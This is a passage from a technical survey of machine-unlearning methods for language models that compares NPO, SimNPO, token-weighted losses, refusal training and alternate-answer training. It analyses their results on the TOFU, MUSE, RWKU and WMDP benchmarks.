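They trace this to β, which they set to the OpenUnlearning library's defaults of 2.5 for SimNPO and 0.1 for NPO. After further training on the other nine digits alone, the retrained network has a loss of about 4.4 on the digit to be forgotten. At that loss and a β of 2.5, SimNPO's weights average about 0.0001. They have *saturated*, meaning they are so close to zero that the forget term has almost no effect, and the rest of the unlearning comes from training on the retain set. NPO's weights remain large, so its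 forget term keeps pushing the network's loss on that digit above the retrained network's.

To check this explanation, they exchanged the two β values.

| Method | β | Average weight when forgetting a digit | Correlation of predicted and actual forget-set gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0008 | 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

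The last column uses the leverage formula from earlier, which predicts the effect of an active forget term. Both methods follow the prediction at a β of 0.1, but neither does at 2.5, because the forget term then has almost no effect and only optimiser noise remains. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the difference between the methods came from β, not the reference model.

The set-up made switching off the forget term look unusually good. In the comparison of average gaps, the "retrained" network came from training the original network on the retain set for 500 steps. Each unlearning run also started from the original network and took 500 steps, with the same optimiser and learning rate. A method whose forget term does almost nothing therefore nearly repeats the run that produced the network it is judged against. The β exchange started from the retrained network itself, so a method could succeed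 by leaving the network unchanged. A language model will not usually forget an author after a short period of training on other authors, so there the forget term has to cause most of the forgetting.

MNIST also cannot test the adjustment for length, because each answer is a single label. It is a weak test of uneven memorisation too when the original network already fits nearly all the labels well. If π_ref is close to 1 for every example, comparing with the reference model is almost the same as using the current probability alone, so the two losses differ mainly in β.

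Another experiment in the same paper shows that forgetting every example equally is not always the right goal. Zhao and colleagues unlearned 200 randomly chosen images of digits and adjusted each method until its average forget loss matched that of a network retrained without those images. The retrained network still classified 94.0% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 95.9% for NPO and 90.4% for SimNPO, so SimNPO was further from the retrained network. SimNPO puts more weight on images that the network still classifies confidently, which spreads the loss more evenly. A retrained network's loss is uneven because it remains confident about ordinary digits and gets a few strange ones wrong.

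### How much of the gain comes from β

On TOFU, too, the reference model assigns nearly all the forget-set answers a probability close to 1 per token. With π_ref close to 1, NPO's weight follows the same curve as SimNPO's, apart from the factor 1/|y|, when SimNPO's β equals NPO's β multiplied by |y|. A SimNPO β of 2.5 therefore matches an NPO β of 0.1 for a 25-token answer and 0.05 for a 50-token answer. Comparing the raw values of 0.1 and 2.5 exaggerates the difference between the methods in language models, though the 25-fold difference is real on single-label data.

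Fan and colleagues searched NPO's β from 0.05 to 0.2 on TOFU's 5% task, which covers the equivalent of SimNPO's β of 2.5 for answers of about 12 to 50 tokens. The choice of β is therefore less likely to explain SimNPO's results on TOFU. However, no single NPO value matches SimNPO's at every length, so dividing by length may account for part of the gain. The test with strongly and weakly memorised halves gives better evidence against the reference model itself, because π_ref differed between the halves.

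Other settings could also explain part of the gain. On the 5% task, the retain weight λ was searched from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. SimNPO needs a smaller value because dividing by length shrinks its forget gradient, but the final balance between forgetting and retaining may still differ. On MUSE, the researchers searched over β, λ and γ for SimNPO but kept the benchmark's settings for NPO, so the large gain on the Harry Potter books is over a baseline that had no comparable search. On WMDP, where both methods used the same λ and the same search range for β (0.05 to 7.5), they forgot equally well and SimNPO scored four points higher on MMLU.

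A fair search also has to account for the effect of β. *EvoMU* (2026), which ran a large grid search to obtain a strong SimNPO baseline, says a larger β typically makes the forget update stronger or sharper. In the gradient above, with no margin, a larger β always lowers the weight on an answer whose probability is below 1. The update therefore becomes sharper, in that it stops more abruptly, but also weaker.

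### Comparisons by other groups

*Temper-Then-Tilt* ran both methods on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, using five random seeds for each. The table gives averages, with the range over the seeds in brackets.

| Task | Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | NPO | 0.79 (0.63–0.97) | 0.63 |
| 5% | SimNPO | 0.75 (0.39–0.99) | 0.65 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.19 (0.07–0.37) | 0.49 |
| 10% | SimNPO | 0.54 (0.003–0.97) | 0.66 |

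The 5% result does not reproduce SimNPO's lead in forget quality. On the 10% task, SimNPO was better on average, and its utility was higher than NPO's with every seed. But one of its five runs failed the forget quality test badly, with a score of 0.003, while all five NPO runs passed. Part of the utility gap may come from tuning, since NPO's chosen learning rate on this task was at the top of the search range and ten times its rate on the 5% task.

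Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods on TOFU's 5% task, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the library's default β values. On retained questions, the KL divergence of the retrained model's predictions from the unlearned model's was 0.78 per token for NPO and 0.065 for SimNPO. On forgotten questions, it was 1.37 for NPO and 2.29 for SimNPO. SimNPO therefore did far less collateral damage here but was further from the retrained model on the material it was supposed to forget. Without runs at other values of β, it is unclear whether NPO could have reached the same trade-off.

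Findings may not carry over between NPO and SimNPO. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) compared ten ways of choosing which parameters to update during unlearning, with 12 runs for each method and loss. Projected Causal ranked first under NPO but eighth under SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, warn that rankings are unreliable when each method is evaluated at a single checkpoint, because the choice of checkpoint can change which method looks best. They compare whole trade-off curves between forgetting and utility in eight settings. In one setting, they add random noise to training examples and use a statistical test to check whether the model's gradients still carry a trace of it after unlearning. Of the methods compared, including NPO and SimNPO, only their own made the noise undetectable while keeping utility close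 to the original. Their method reduces the dependence between the model's internal representations and the tokens to forget.

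## Suppressing only selected tokens

SimNPO changes how strongly unlearning acts on each answer, but every token within an answer still gets the same weight. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, argue that this causes much of the damage, because only some of an answer's words carry the fact to forget. Zhou and colleagues give a TOFU answer as an example, shown here with the unwanted words in bold:

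Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in **Kuwait City, Kuwait**.

The question asks for this invented author's city and country of birth. The author's name in the answer only repeats the question, and a retrained model would still learn the phrase "was born" from the retained biographies. Suppressing that phrase here may make the model less likely to produce it in other answers.

NPO doesn't prevent this, because its loss depends only on the log-ratio of the whole answer. A log-ratio of −10 can mean that one token fell from near certainty to a probability of 0.000045, or that ten tokens each fell to 37% of their earlier probability. The first change could remove the city and leave the rest of the sentence intact, while the second damages the whole sentence.

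### Weighting tokens by their probability

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues proposed losses that give every token its own weight. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), one of the methods in the entanglement experiment described earlier, minimises

L_WGA(θ) = average over the forget set of the sum over tokens of pᵢ^α log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's current probability for token i, given the tokens before it. The factor pᵢ^α acts as a weight on that token's gradient-ascent step. In the simple classifier from earlier, it changes the update factor from 1 − p to p^α(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model forgets. If α is zero, WGA becomes gradient ascent.

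*Token-wise NPO* (TNPO) applies NPO's adaptive weight to each token separately:

wᵢ = 2pᵢ^β / (pᵢ^β + p_ref,ᵢ^β)

where p_ref,ᵢ is the token's probability under the reference model. A combined version, WTNPO, multiplies this weight by pᵢ^α.

These weights stop the suppression of tokens that are already unlikely, but they don't pick out the tokens that carry the fact. Suppose the probability of "born" has fallen from 0.99 to 0.9, and that of "Kuwait" from 0.99 to 0.01. With the settings Wang and colleagues use on TOFU's 5% task (β = 4 for TNPO and α = 5 for WGA), TNPO's weight is 0.81 on "born" and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on "Kuwait", while WGA's weights are 0.59 and 10⁻¹⁰. The model has almost stopped naming the place, so nearly all the remaining suppression falls on "born", which doesn't carry the fact.

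Their tests on TOFU added a KL penalty on the retain set to every method. Their main measure is *extraction strength*, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 2 tokens of a 10-token answer scores 0.8. The score should be high for retained answers and low for forgotten ones. These are the results for Llama-2-7B.

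| Model | 5%: retained | 5%: forgotten | 5%: utility | 10%: retained | 10%: forgotten | 10%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TNPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| WTNPO | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

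All three token-level losses also beat NPO on both extraction scores with the smaller Phi-1.5. None of them needs labels. WGA doesn't need a reference model either, but the KL penalty still requires a reference model and retain data.

Forget quality results differed between the two models. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, every method failed. NPO scored about 5 × 10⁻⁵, WGA 8 × 10⁻⁸ and TNPO 10⁻¹⁴, the same as before unlearning. On Phi-1.5, WGA and TNPO passed with 0.27 and 0.11, while NPO scored 0.0004. Wang and colleagues trust extraction strength more, since they aim to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible.

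### Saturation and importance

A token may deserve a high weight because the model has not yet forgotten it, or because it carries the meaning of the answer. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these criteria *saturation* and *importance* and test them separately. Their saturation weight is pᵢ/(pᵢ + τ), with τ set to 1, so it falls as the model forgets. To test importance, they labelled the tokens in TOFU by hand, with four people reviewing each example, and gave important tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3.

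On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, the hand labels gave extraction scores of 0.41 on retained answers and 0.09 on forgotten ones. Saturation gave 0.39 and 0.06, and multiplying the two weights gave 0.43 and 0.06. These differences are small, and the paper's text reverses the first two results, describing saturation as retaining more and the hand labels as forgetting more. The labels therefore brought no clear advantage, although they took a lot of work.

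Yang and colleagues also noticed that the important tokens tended to be the less probable ones in each answer. This makes sense, since "Kuwait" is harder to predict than "in". They therefore replaced the labels with 1 − pᵢ. Their final method, SatImp, uses the weight

wᵢ = pᵢ^β₁ × (1 − pᵢ)^β₂

with β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1. This weight is largest, about 0.067, when the token's probability is 0.83. It is 0.0095 at a probability of 0.99 and practically zero at 0.01. The next table compares SatImp with NPO and WGA on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, all with a retain loss.

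| Model | Retained | Forgotten | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| WGA | 0.66 | 0.0002 | 0.62 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| SatImp | 0.69 | 0.003 | 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

NPO kept far more in this comparison than in Wang and colleagues' runs, where it scored 0.17 on retained answers, and WGA's lead in retention shrank from 0.30 to 0.09. The two comparisons used different values of β and different retain terms, so the set-up probably caused much of NPO's earlier deficit.

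SatImp leaves the model with lower forget quality than it had before unlearning. Yang and colleagues consider this measure poorly suited to language models, but it is relevant if the goal is to match the retrained model, as it is for NPO.

They also dispute Wang and colleagues' suggestion that NPO concentrates on key tokens. In their plots, NPO and SimNPO put more weight on tokens with high probability, which is saturation. Since NPO weights whole answers, this pattern must come from differences between answers. Wang and colleagues' own examples suggest that the token-wise version, TNPO, doesn't concentrate on key tokens either. In an answer about an author who won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO put small weights on some pieces of the prize's name and a relatively large one on "his".

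*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, uses almost the same weight as WGA. It replaces the reference model's probability with 1 − pᵢ, which gives each token the weight βpᵢ^β/(pᵢ^β + (1 − pᵢ)^β), divided by the length of the answer. When β is 1, this is pᵢ divided by the length, which matches WGA with α = 1 apart from the length adjustment. In one Harry Potter example, the method lowered the probability of words such as "magical" most, while NPO's reductions were more even. This is encouraging, but one example can't show that such weights generally fall on the right words.

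### Labelling the unwanted words

Zhou and colleagues chose the words to suppress before unlearning began. For TOFU, they asked GPT-4o to list the words that directly answer each question, leaving out the author's name unless the question asks for it. They ran this three times on the 1% forget set, and any two runs had 87% to 91% of their combined words in common.

Their alternative uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. They hide each word in turn and count it as general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly. In the birthplace example, DistilBERT correctly predicts "was born in" but not the author's name, so the name counts as unwanted too. GPT-4o's labels gave better results, but getting them requires sending the private or copyrighted text to another company's model.

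Choosing the right words was not enough by itself. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, model utility on the 5% task still fell from 0.76 to 0.21, compared with 0.11 for ordinary NPO. The loss on the general words rose even though the objective no longer included them, presumably because all the words share the same parameters. The remedy was a *preservation loss*, which trains the model to keep predicting the general words:

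−log π_θ(general words | x)

Zhou and colleagues also replaced NPO on the unwanted words. NPO can make a token less likely by raising other tokens' logits, which may disturb unrelated answers. Their *logit preference loss* therefore lowers the unwanted tokens' logits directly:

−(2/β) log σ(β × average over unwanted tokens of (z_ref − z_θ))

where z_ref and z_θ are a token's logits in the reference model and the current model. The weight on the gradient shrinks in the same way as NPO's. One weakness is that lowering every logit by the same amount would reduce this loss without changing any probability.

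The sum of the two losses is *targeted preference optimisation* (TPO). These are the scores on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget quality, with retain loss | Model utility, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| NPO on unwanted words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

TPO preserved more utility without retain data than NPO did with it, because the general words in the forget set partly replaced the retain set. The comparison somewhat favours TPO, since the researchers searched over β for TPO but fixed it at 0.1 for NPO. On Llama-3.2-3B without a retain loss, TPO's forget quality was slightly lower than NPO's (0.54 against 0.63), but its utility was 0.54 and NPO's was zero.

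On MUSE, Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT to select tokens because the Harry Potter texts were too long for GPT-4o. Without a retain loss, TPO and NPO both scored zero on retained facts for the books and the news articles. With a retain loss, TPO scored 42.1 on retained facts for the books, compared with 10.6 for NPO and 52.7 for SimNPO.

In the news-article test with a retain loss added, TPO's privacy leakage was −6.1, close to the ideal of zero, while NPO's was 109.6. But TPO also scored 54.7 on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 45.0 for NPO and 31.7 for the retrained model, so it still retained much of their factual content after selective suppression.

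### Learning which tokens to suppress

Labels become unnecessary if the retain set can show which tokens are safe to suppress. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the *retain conflict* of a set A of forget-set tokens as

κ(A) = minimum over θ of [R(θ) − R* + sum over tokens i in A of (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ_min)]

Here R(θ) is the retain loss and R* its lowest possible value, while ℓᵢ(θ) is the forget loss on token i and ℓ_min its lowest possible value. If the conflict κ(A) is near zero, some model can forget the tokens in A and still do as well as possible on the retain set. "Kuwait City" should have a low conflict, while "was" should have a high one because the model must still predict it in the same position in retained biographies.

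Yüce and colleagues then choose the model and a fixed number of tokens together, to minimise the retain loss plus the forget loss on the chosen tokens. Their recovery theorem states that this finds the right tokens if the forget set divides into two groups:

- the fact-bearing tokens, whose conflict is at most ε when taken all together;
- the structural tokens, each of which has a conflict of at least ε + δ on its own, where δ is above zero.

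The proof uses the lowest total loss for any choice A of k tokens, which is R* + kℓ_min + κ(A). Only the conflict κ(A) depends on the choice, so the best choice is the one with the least conflict. For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.4, any k fact-bearing tokens have a conflict of at most 0.1, while adding one structural token raises it to at least 0.5. The proof requires that k not exceed the number of fact-bearing tokens. It also requires the forget loss to have a minimum, which rules out plain gradient ascent.

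The assumption of two separate groups is a strong one for a large language model, because it holds only if the model cannot treat each context separately. A flexible enough model could learn to avoid "was" after this author's name and use it normally everywhere else. The conflict for "was" would then also be near zero, and the theorem would not apply.

Calculating κ would take a separate optimisation for every token, so Yüce and colleagues instead use *Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning* (ATWU), which gives each token a score g between 0 and 1, calculated from the model's internal representation of the token. All scores start at 0.5. Training updates the model and the scoring rule in turn, keeping one fixed while the other changes. Penalties push the scores towards 0 or 1 and hold their average near a chosen share ρ.

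While the model is fixed, changing the scores can lower the forget loss only by moving weight towards tokens that already have a low forget loss. These are likely to be tokens that the model has forgotten despite its training on the retain set, so the conflict affects the scores indirectly. ATWU's forget loss on a token is

g × p^(βg) × log p

For a fully selected token (g = 1), the loss is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), which is about 0.14 when β is 0.5. Unlike NPO's loss, it therefore has a target probability, but β sets that target without reference to the retrained model.

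ATWU needs the retain set and a suitable value of ρ, but no labels or second model. Yüce and colleagues tested it with paraphrased questions, had GPT-5.4-mini judge the answers, and counted the worst result among the paraphrases. They unlearned 10% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B, and facts about ten real people from Phi-3-Mini using the RWKU benchmark. The table shows the percentage fall in each judged score, which should be large for forgotten material and small for retained material.

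| Method | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: retained | RWKU: forgotten | RWKU: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 78.0 | 26.1 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 77.3 | 29.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

The gains over NPO are large, though each figure comes from a single run. RMU also achieved such gains without selecting tokens, scoring 87.2 and 1.3 on TOFU. On RWKU, the difference between the two falls was 8.5 points for NPO, 18.9 for the NPO loss with ATWU's scores, and 58.7 for ATWU with its own loss.

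Yüce and colleagues checked the scores against Zhou and colleagues' word labels. ATWU's scores separated unwanted from general tokens with an AUC of 0.75. The importance weight had an AUC of about 0.67, and saturation had 0.33, which is worse than chance. This confirms that the problem with "born" and "Kuwait" above also occurs in real answers.

A further experiment on Llama-3.2-1B separated the choice of tokens from the choice of loss. The score was the percentage fall on forgotten material minus the percentage fall on retained material. Plain gradient ascent with correct token labels scored 39.5, slightly below the 41.5 for WGA without labels. The bounded loss p^β log p with the same labels scored 86.2, and ATWU scored 78.1. Good token selection can therefore help a great deal, but only with a loss that stops lowering the tokens' probability once they are unlikely.

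### Facts that do not sit in a few tokens

Token selection suits the birthplace example because a place name is easy to mark. Another TOFU question is how the professions of Moshe Ben-David's parents influenced his writing. The answer, that his work shows close attention to detail and a reverence for knowledge, is a whole clause of ordinary words. Marking the clause would suppress much of the language that token selection is meant to protect, but the model would keep the fact if the clause were left unmarked.

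Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when knowledge is spread over many words, as with the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Yang and colleagues' results on that benchmark show how hard it is to remove such knowledge without also losing general knowledge. SatImp reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.6% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 32.0%. NPO kept 56.1% on MMLU but only reduced biology accuracy to 52.6%.

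A model that no longer completes "was born in" with "Kuwait City" might still paraphrase the answer by saying that the author comes from the Kuwaiti capital. In Yüce and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-1B, WGA reduced extraction strength on the forgotten answers from 0.71 to 0.06, but the judged score on paraphrased questions fell by only half. FUNDIAL, which suppresses nouns, nearly equalled ATWU on extraction strength but scored less than half as high on the judged test. The extraction scores in the earlier tables may therefore overstate how much these methods make a model forget.

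Token selection can remove the overlap in grammar between two biographies, but not the overlap in content, because retained facts may also need the tokens that carry the forgotten one. Suppose the model must forget that an author was born in Kuwait City. "Kuwait City" is still the right answer to a question about the capital of Kuwait, and a retained author could have been born there too. A fixed label marks the words for suppression regardless, and the preservation loss protects only the other words in the sentence. ATWU might give "Kuwait City" a low score if suppressing it hurt the retain set, but then the model would keep the birthplace it was meant to forget.

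ATWU lost 22.7% of its retained score on RWKU but only 3.5% on TOFU, possibly because RWKU tests facts about real people, which connect to many other things a model knows, while TOFU uses fictional authors. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even some of the words in bold may not need suppressing. The surname Al-Kuwaiti suggests Kuwait, so a model retrained without this author's data might still guess the country correctly. Driving the probability of "Kuwait" towards zero would then remove an inference that the model could make without the deleted data.

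## Giving the model something to say instead

NPO's loss does not specify what the model should say in place of the suppressed tokens, however those tokens are chosen. The replacement may be a sensible alternative, nonsense or a paraphrase that still reveals the fact.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model can give only four answers when asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with a separate logit for each. The table shows two ways of cutting the true answer's probability from 90% to about 6%.

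| Answer | Before | Lowering one logit | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kuwait City" | 90% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| "The Kuwaiti capital" | 6% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| "Cairo" | 3% | 28.2% | 7.7% |
| "Running running" | 1% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

In the third column, only the true answer's logit falls, by about 5. The freed probability goes to the other answers in their existing ratio of 6 to 3 to 1.

Gradient ascent instead lowers the true answer's logit at each step in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability, and raises every other logit in proportion to the probability of its own answer. The most likely alternative therefore rises fastest, and its higher probability makes it rise faster still at the next step. Ren and Sutherland call this effect *squeezing*, as Wang and colleagues explain in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. NPO has the same result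 here because its adaptive weight multiplies all four changes equally. The model rarely outputs "Kuwait City" any more, but its output reveals the birthplace in other words 85% of the time.

In a real language model, answers share tokens and parameters rather than each having a separate logit. Suppressing one answer can therefore make the paraphrase less likely too, and perhaps every other coherent sentence. If the logits of the first three answers all fell by 6, "Running running" would have a probability of 80%.

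Both failures occur on TOFU. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes answers from a model trained with NPO on the 10% task. When asked which language an invented author writes in, the model still gave the correct answer, English, and added Korean. When asked about another author's award, it repeated "hopefully" and "nor" until the answer ended.

Model utility misses such failures because it excludes the forget set. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced *forget utility*, for which GPT-4o mini judges whether answers about the forgotten authors are sensible and consistent with the question. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss had a model utility of 0.64, slightly above the original model's 0.62, but a forget utility of only 0.20, compared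 with 1.0 for the retrained model. The paper's ablation table lists a forget utility of 0.52 for NPO on the same task, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

A fluent false answer about a real person can be worse than gibberish. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) made a model forget a singer's legal guardianship. When asked about a well-known incident from that time, the NPO model described a sex scandal instead.

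### Whether NPO has a hidden target

Wang and colleagues' finding that NPO moves steadily towards some set of answers, described earlier, is the main evidence against the view that it has no target. Their score at each checkpoint is the dot product of NPO's gradient and the gradient of L_end, the cross-entropy loss on the finished model's answers to held-out questions (the *endpoints*):

δ = (gradient of L_end) · (gradient of L_NPO)

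A small NPO step of size η lowers the endpoint loss by about ηδ. If the two gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1), δ is 4, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.04. Wang and colleagues tested this approximation on DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and found that it matched the actual one-step changes almost perfectly.

For NPO, δ was positive at every checkpoint. A positive average is nearly guaranteed, because a finished model normally gives its own answers a higher probability than the original model did, and the steps in between must have produced that rise. The consistency is more informative, because it means no checkpoint showed the run heading away from where it ended. PPO's score stayed slightly below zero.

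A steady target can still be a bad one. In the four-answer example, every gradient step makes "the Kuwaiti capital" more likely, so δ would stay positive while the model learned to leak the fact. δ would also be positive if the model moved steadily towards gibberish.

The result may not carry over to NPO with a retain loss either, because adding something for the model to learn can change what suppression does. In DPO, which also trains on preferred answers, the part of the loss that suppresses rejected answers had no clear tendency towards the endpoints on prompts like those used in training. On a different set of prompts, it first pushed away from the endpoints and only later towards them.

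### Training the model to refuse

The simplest replacement is a refusal. DPO, for example, can use "I don't know" as the preferred answer to every question in the forget set. But if the target is always the same, the model can learn to produce it regardless of the question, and then it also refuses questions outside the forget set, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Mekala and colleagues add that a stock phrase is very different from anything the model would otherwise have said, so learning it takes larger changes to the weights.

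In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this spread on RWKU, the benchmark of facts about real people. After refusal training, the model did worse on knowledge it was meant to keep, mainly when the test used the same question-and-answer format as the training data.

The damage varies widely between implementations. On TOFU's 10% task, Mekala and colleagues used grid search to tune DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and kept a model utility of 0.59. Qin and colleagues report 0.05 for their DPO baseline, even though both groups added a retain loss.

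*JensUn*, from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains towards "No idea" with a gentler loss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M)

where M is the average of P and Q. It can never exceed log 2, or 0.69. JensUn minimises it between the model's next-token distribution and one that puts all its probability on the next token of the refusal. A second term keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones.

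Singh and colleagues argue that this loss helps most at the start of training. If q is the model's probability for the refusal token, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

- 2(1 − q) for KL divergence;
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

When q is 0.001, the gradient is 2.0 with KL divergence and 0.007 with Jensen–Shannon divergence. The retain term has no gradient at the start of training, because the model still matches the original. Training with KL divergence therefore begins with large, unopposed steps towards the refusal, while with Jensen–Shannon divergence the refusal and retain gradients both start near zero and grow together.

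The main test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and questions on five little-known historical topics. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions in the prompt. JensUn reduced accuracy from 76% to 0% on the forget set and from 60.1% to 56.0% on the retain set. NPO ended at 6% and 44.8%, and the KL version at 1% and 51.3%. When JensUn was tested on related questions, 4.2% of its answers contained a refusal or broke down, so the refusals spread little here.

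In RWKU, the forget set consists of passages about ten famous people. JensUn lowered accuracy on questions about them to 6.1%, compared with 50.4% for NPO. It also lowered accuracy on retained questions from 60.8% to 42.4%, a considerable loss, though slightly smaller than NPO's.

JensUn also resisted relearning, but only when unlearning ran for longer. Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten facts returned to 23% in the model unlearned for the default 200 steps, but to 3% in the one unlearned for 400.

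But many of JensUn's answers are not proper refusals. In the 2026 follow-up, Peleg and colleagues made models forget four topics one after another and counted how many of the models' answers to forget-set questions were gibberish. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Method | Facts still recoverable | Gibberish | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 0.4 | 53.2 |
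| GradDiff | 38.0 | 84.1 | 47.4 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 25.3 | 43.3 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 |

In one example, the JensUn model began with "No", the first word of its refusal "No idea", and continued with "doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani". This may be because JensUn repeats or cuts "No idea" to the length of the original answer, so a one-token answer trains the model on "No" and nothing after it.

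JensUn++ trains the model to answer with a full sentence, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information," based on how the original model responds to questions about things that don't exist. It also places the first few words of the true answer before some refusals, so that the model learns to stop even after it has begun to reveal the fact. A third change rescales the forget gradient to the size of the retain gradient. The model still loses some accuracy on the most closely related material, such as other facts about the space shuttle Challenger when it has to forget the shuttle's destruction. Accuracy there fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, compared with 24.0% for NPO.

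Peleg and colleagues consider refusal the only acceptable result, because developers cannot control what a model will invent when its original answer is merely suppressed. On TOFU, however, a model retrained without an author's data usually makes up a plausible biography, so a model that consistently refuses is easy to tell apart from it.

### Supplying plausible wrong answers

*Alternate preference optimisation* (AltPO) is meant to make the model give the kind of answer a retrained model might invent. Mekala and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite each forget-set answer with different facts. They then apply the DPO loss, with the invented answer as preferred and the true answer as rejected, and add a retain loss. By default they use five invented answers per question and cut training from ten epochs to two, which keeps the computation about equal to NPO's.

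The next table gives their results on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-2-7B. The last column shows the result of applying the statistical test used for forget quality, with the same threshold of 0.05, to scores from a gibberish classifier.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility | Text cleanness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
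| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

AltPO has slightly better forget quality than NPO, and its answers are much better. Most of its remaining errors were slight changes to authors' names.

AltPO still needs to suppress the true answers, as NPO does. When Mekala and colleagues trained only on the invented answers, forget quality stayed below 10⁻¹¹, because learning a new answer does not remove the old one. When they replaced the DPO loss with ordinary training on the invented answers and gradient ascent on the true ones, forget quality was 0.14 and forget utility was 0.49.

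Forget quality also varied with the number of invented answers per question. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues want several answers so that the model doesn't become certain of a single false one. They measure certainty by the probability the model gives its own responses, which fell from 0.87 with one invented answer to 0.78 with five. Lower certainty may be safer, but the retrained model scored 0.89, so one answer matched it more closely than five on this measure.

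A model trained on the true answers may also include them in the answers that are meant to be false. Mekala and colleagues tried generating the false answers with a base Llama-2 model that had not been trained on TOFU. Forget quality was about the same, at 0.71, and forget utility rose to 0.94.

### The costs of counterfactual training

TOFU's questions are about fictitious authors, so a false birthplace for one of them contradicts nothing else the model knows. Ye and colleagues tested the approach on the real people in RWKU, where it did much worse. Their *retain cost* is the fall in accuracy on retained questions divided by the fall on forgotten ones. They also used HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, to measure how often a model avoids false statements on unrelated topics. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages except for the retain cost.

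| Method | Forgotten | Retained | Retain cost | No hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 92.1 | – | 70.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8 | 79.3 | 0.28 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 35.1 | 73.1 | 0.33 | 66.2 |
| Refusal training | 51.7 | 74.1 | 0.44 | 85.1 |
| AltPO | 28.1 | 52.8 | 0.61 | 45.4 |
| DPO with false answers | 36.8 | 41.0 | 0.92 | 44.9 |
| Training on false passages | 62.4 | 53.2 | 1.30 | 38.2 |

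The ratio can mislead when methods forget different amounts, because damage may grow faster than forgetting. AltPO forgot more than NPO, so the ratio may overstate its disadvantage. But DPO with false answers forgot almost exactly as much as NPO, and its retained accuracy was still 32 points lower.

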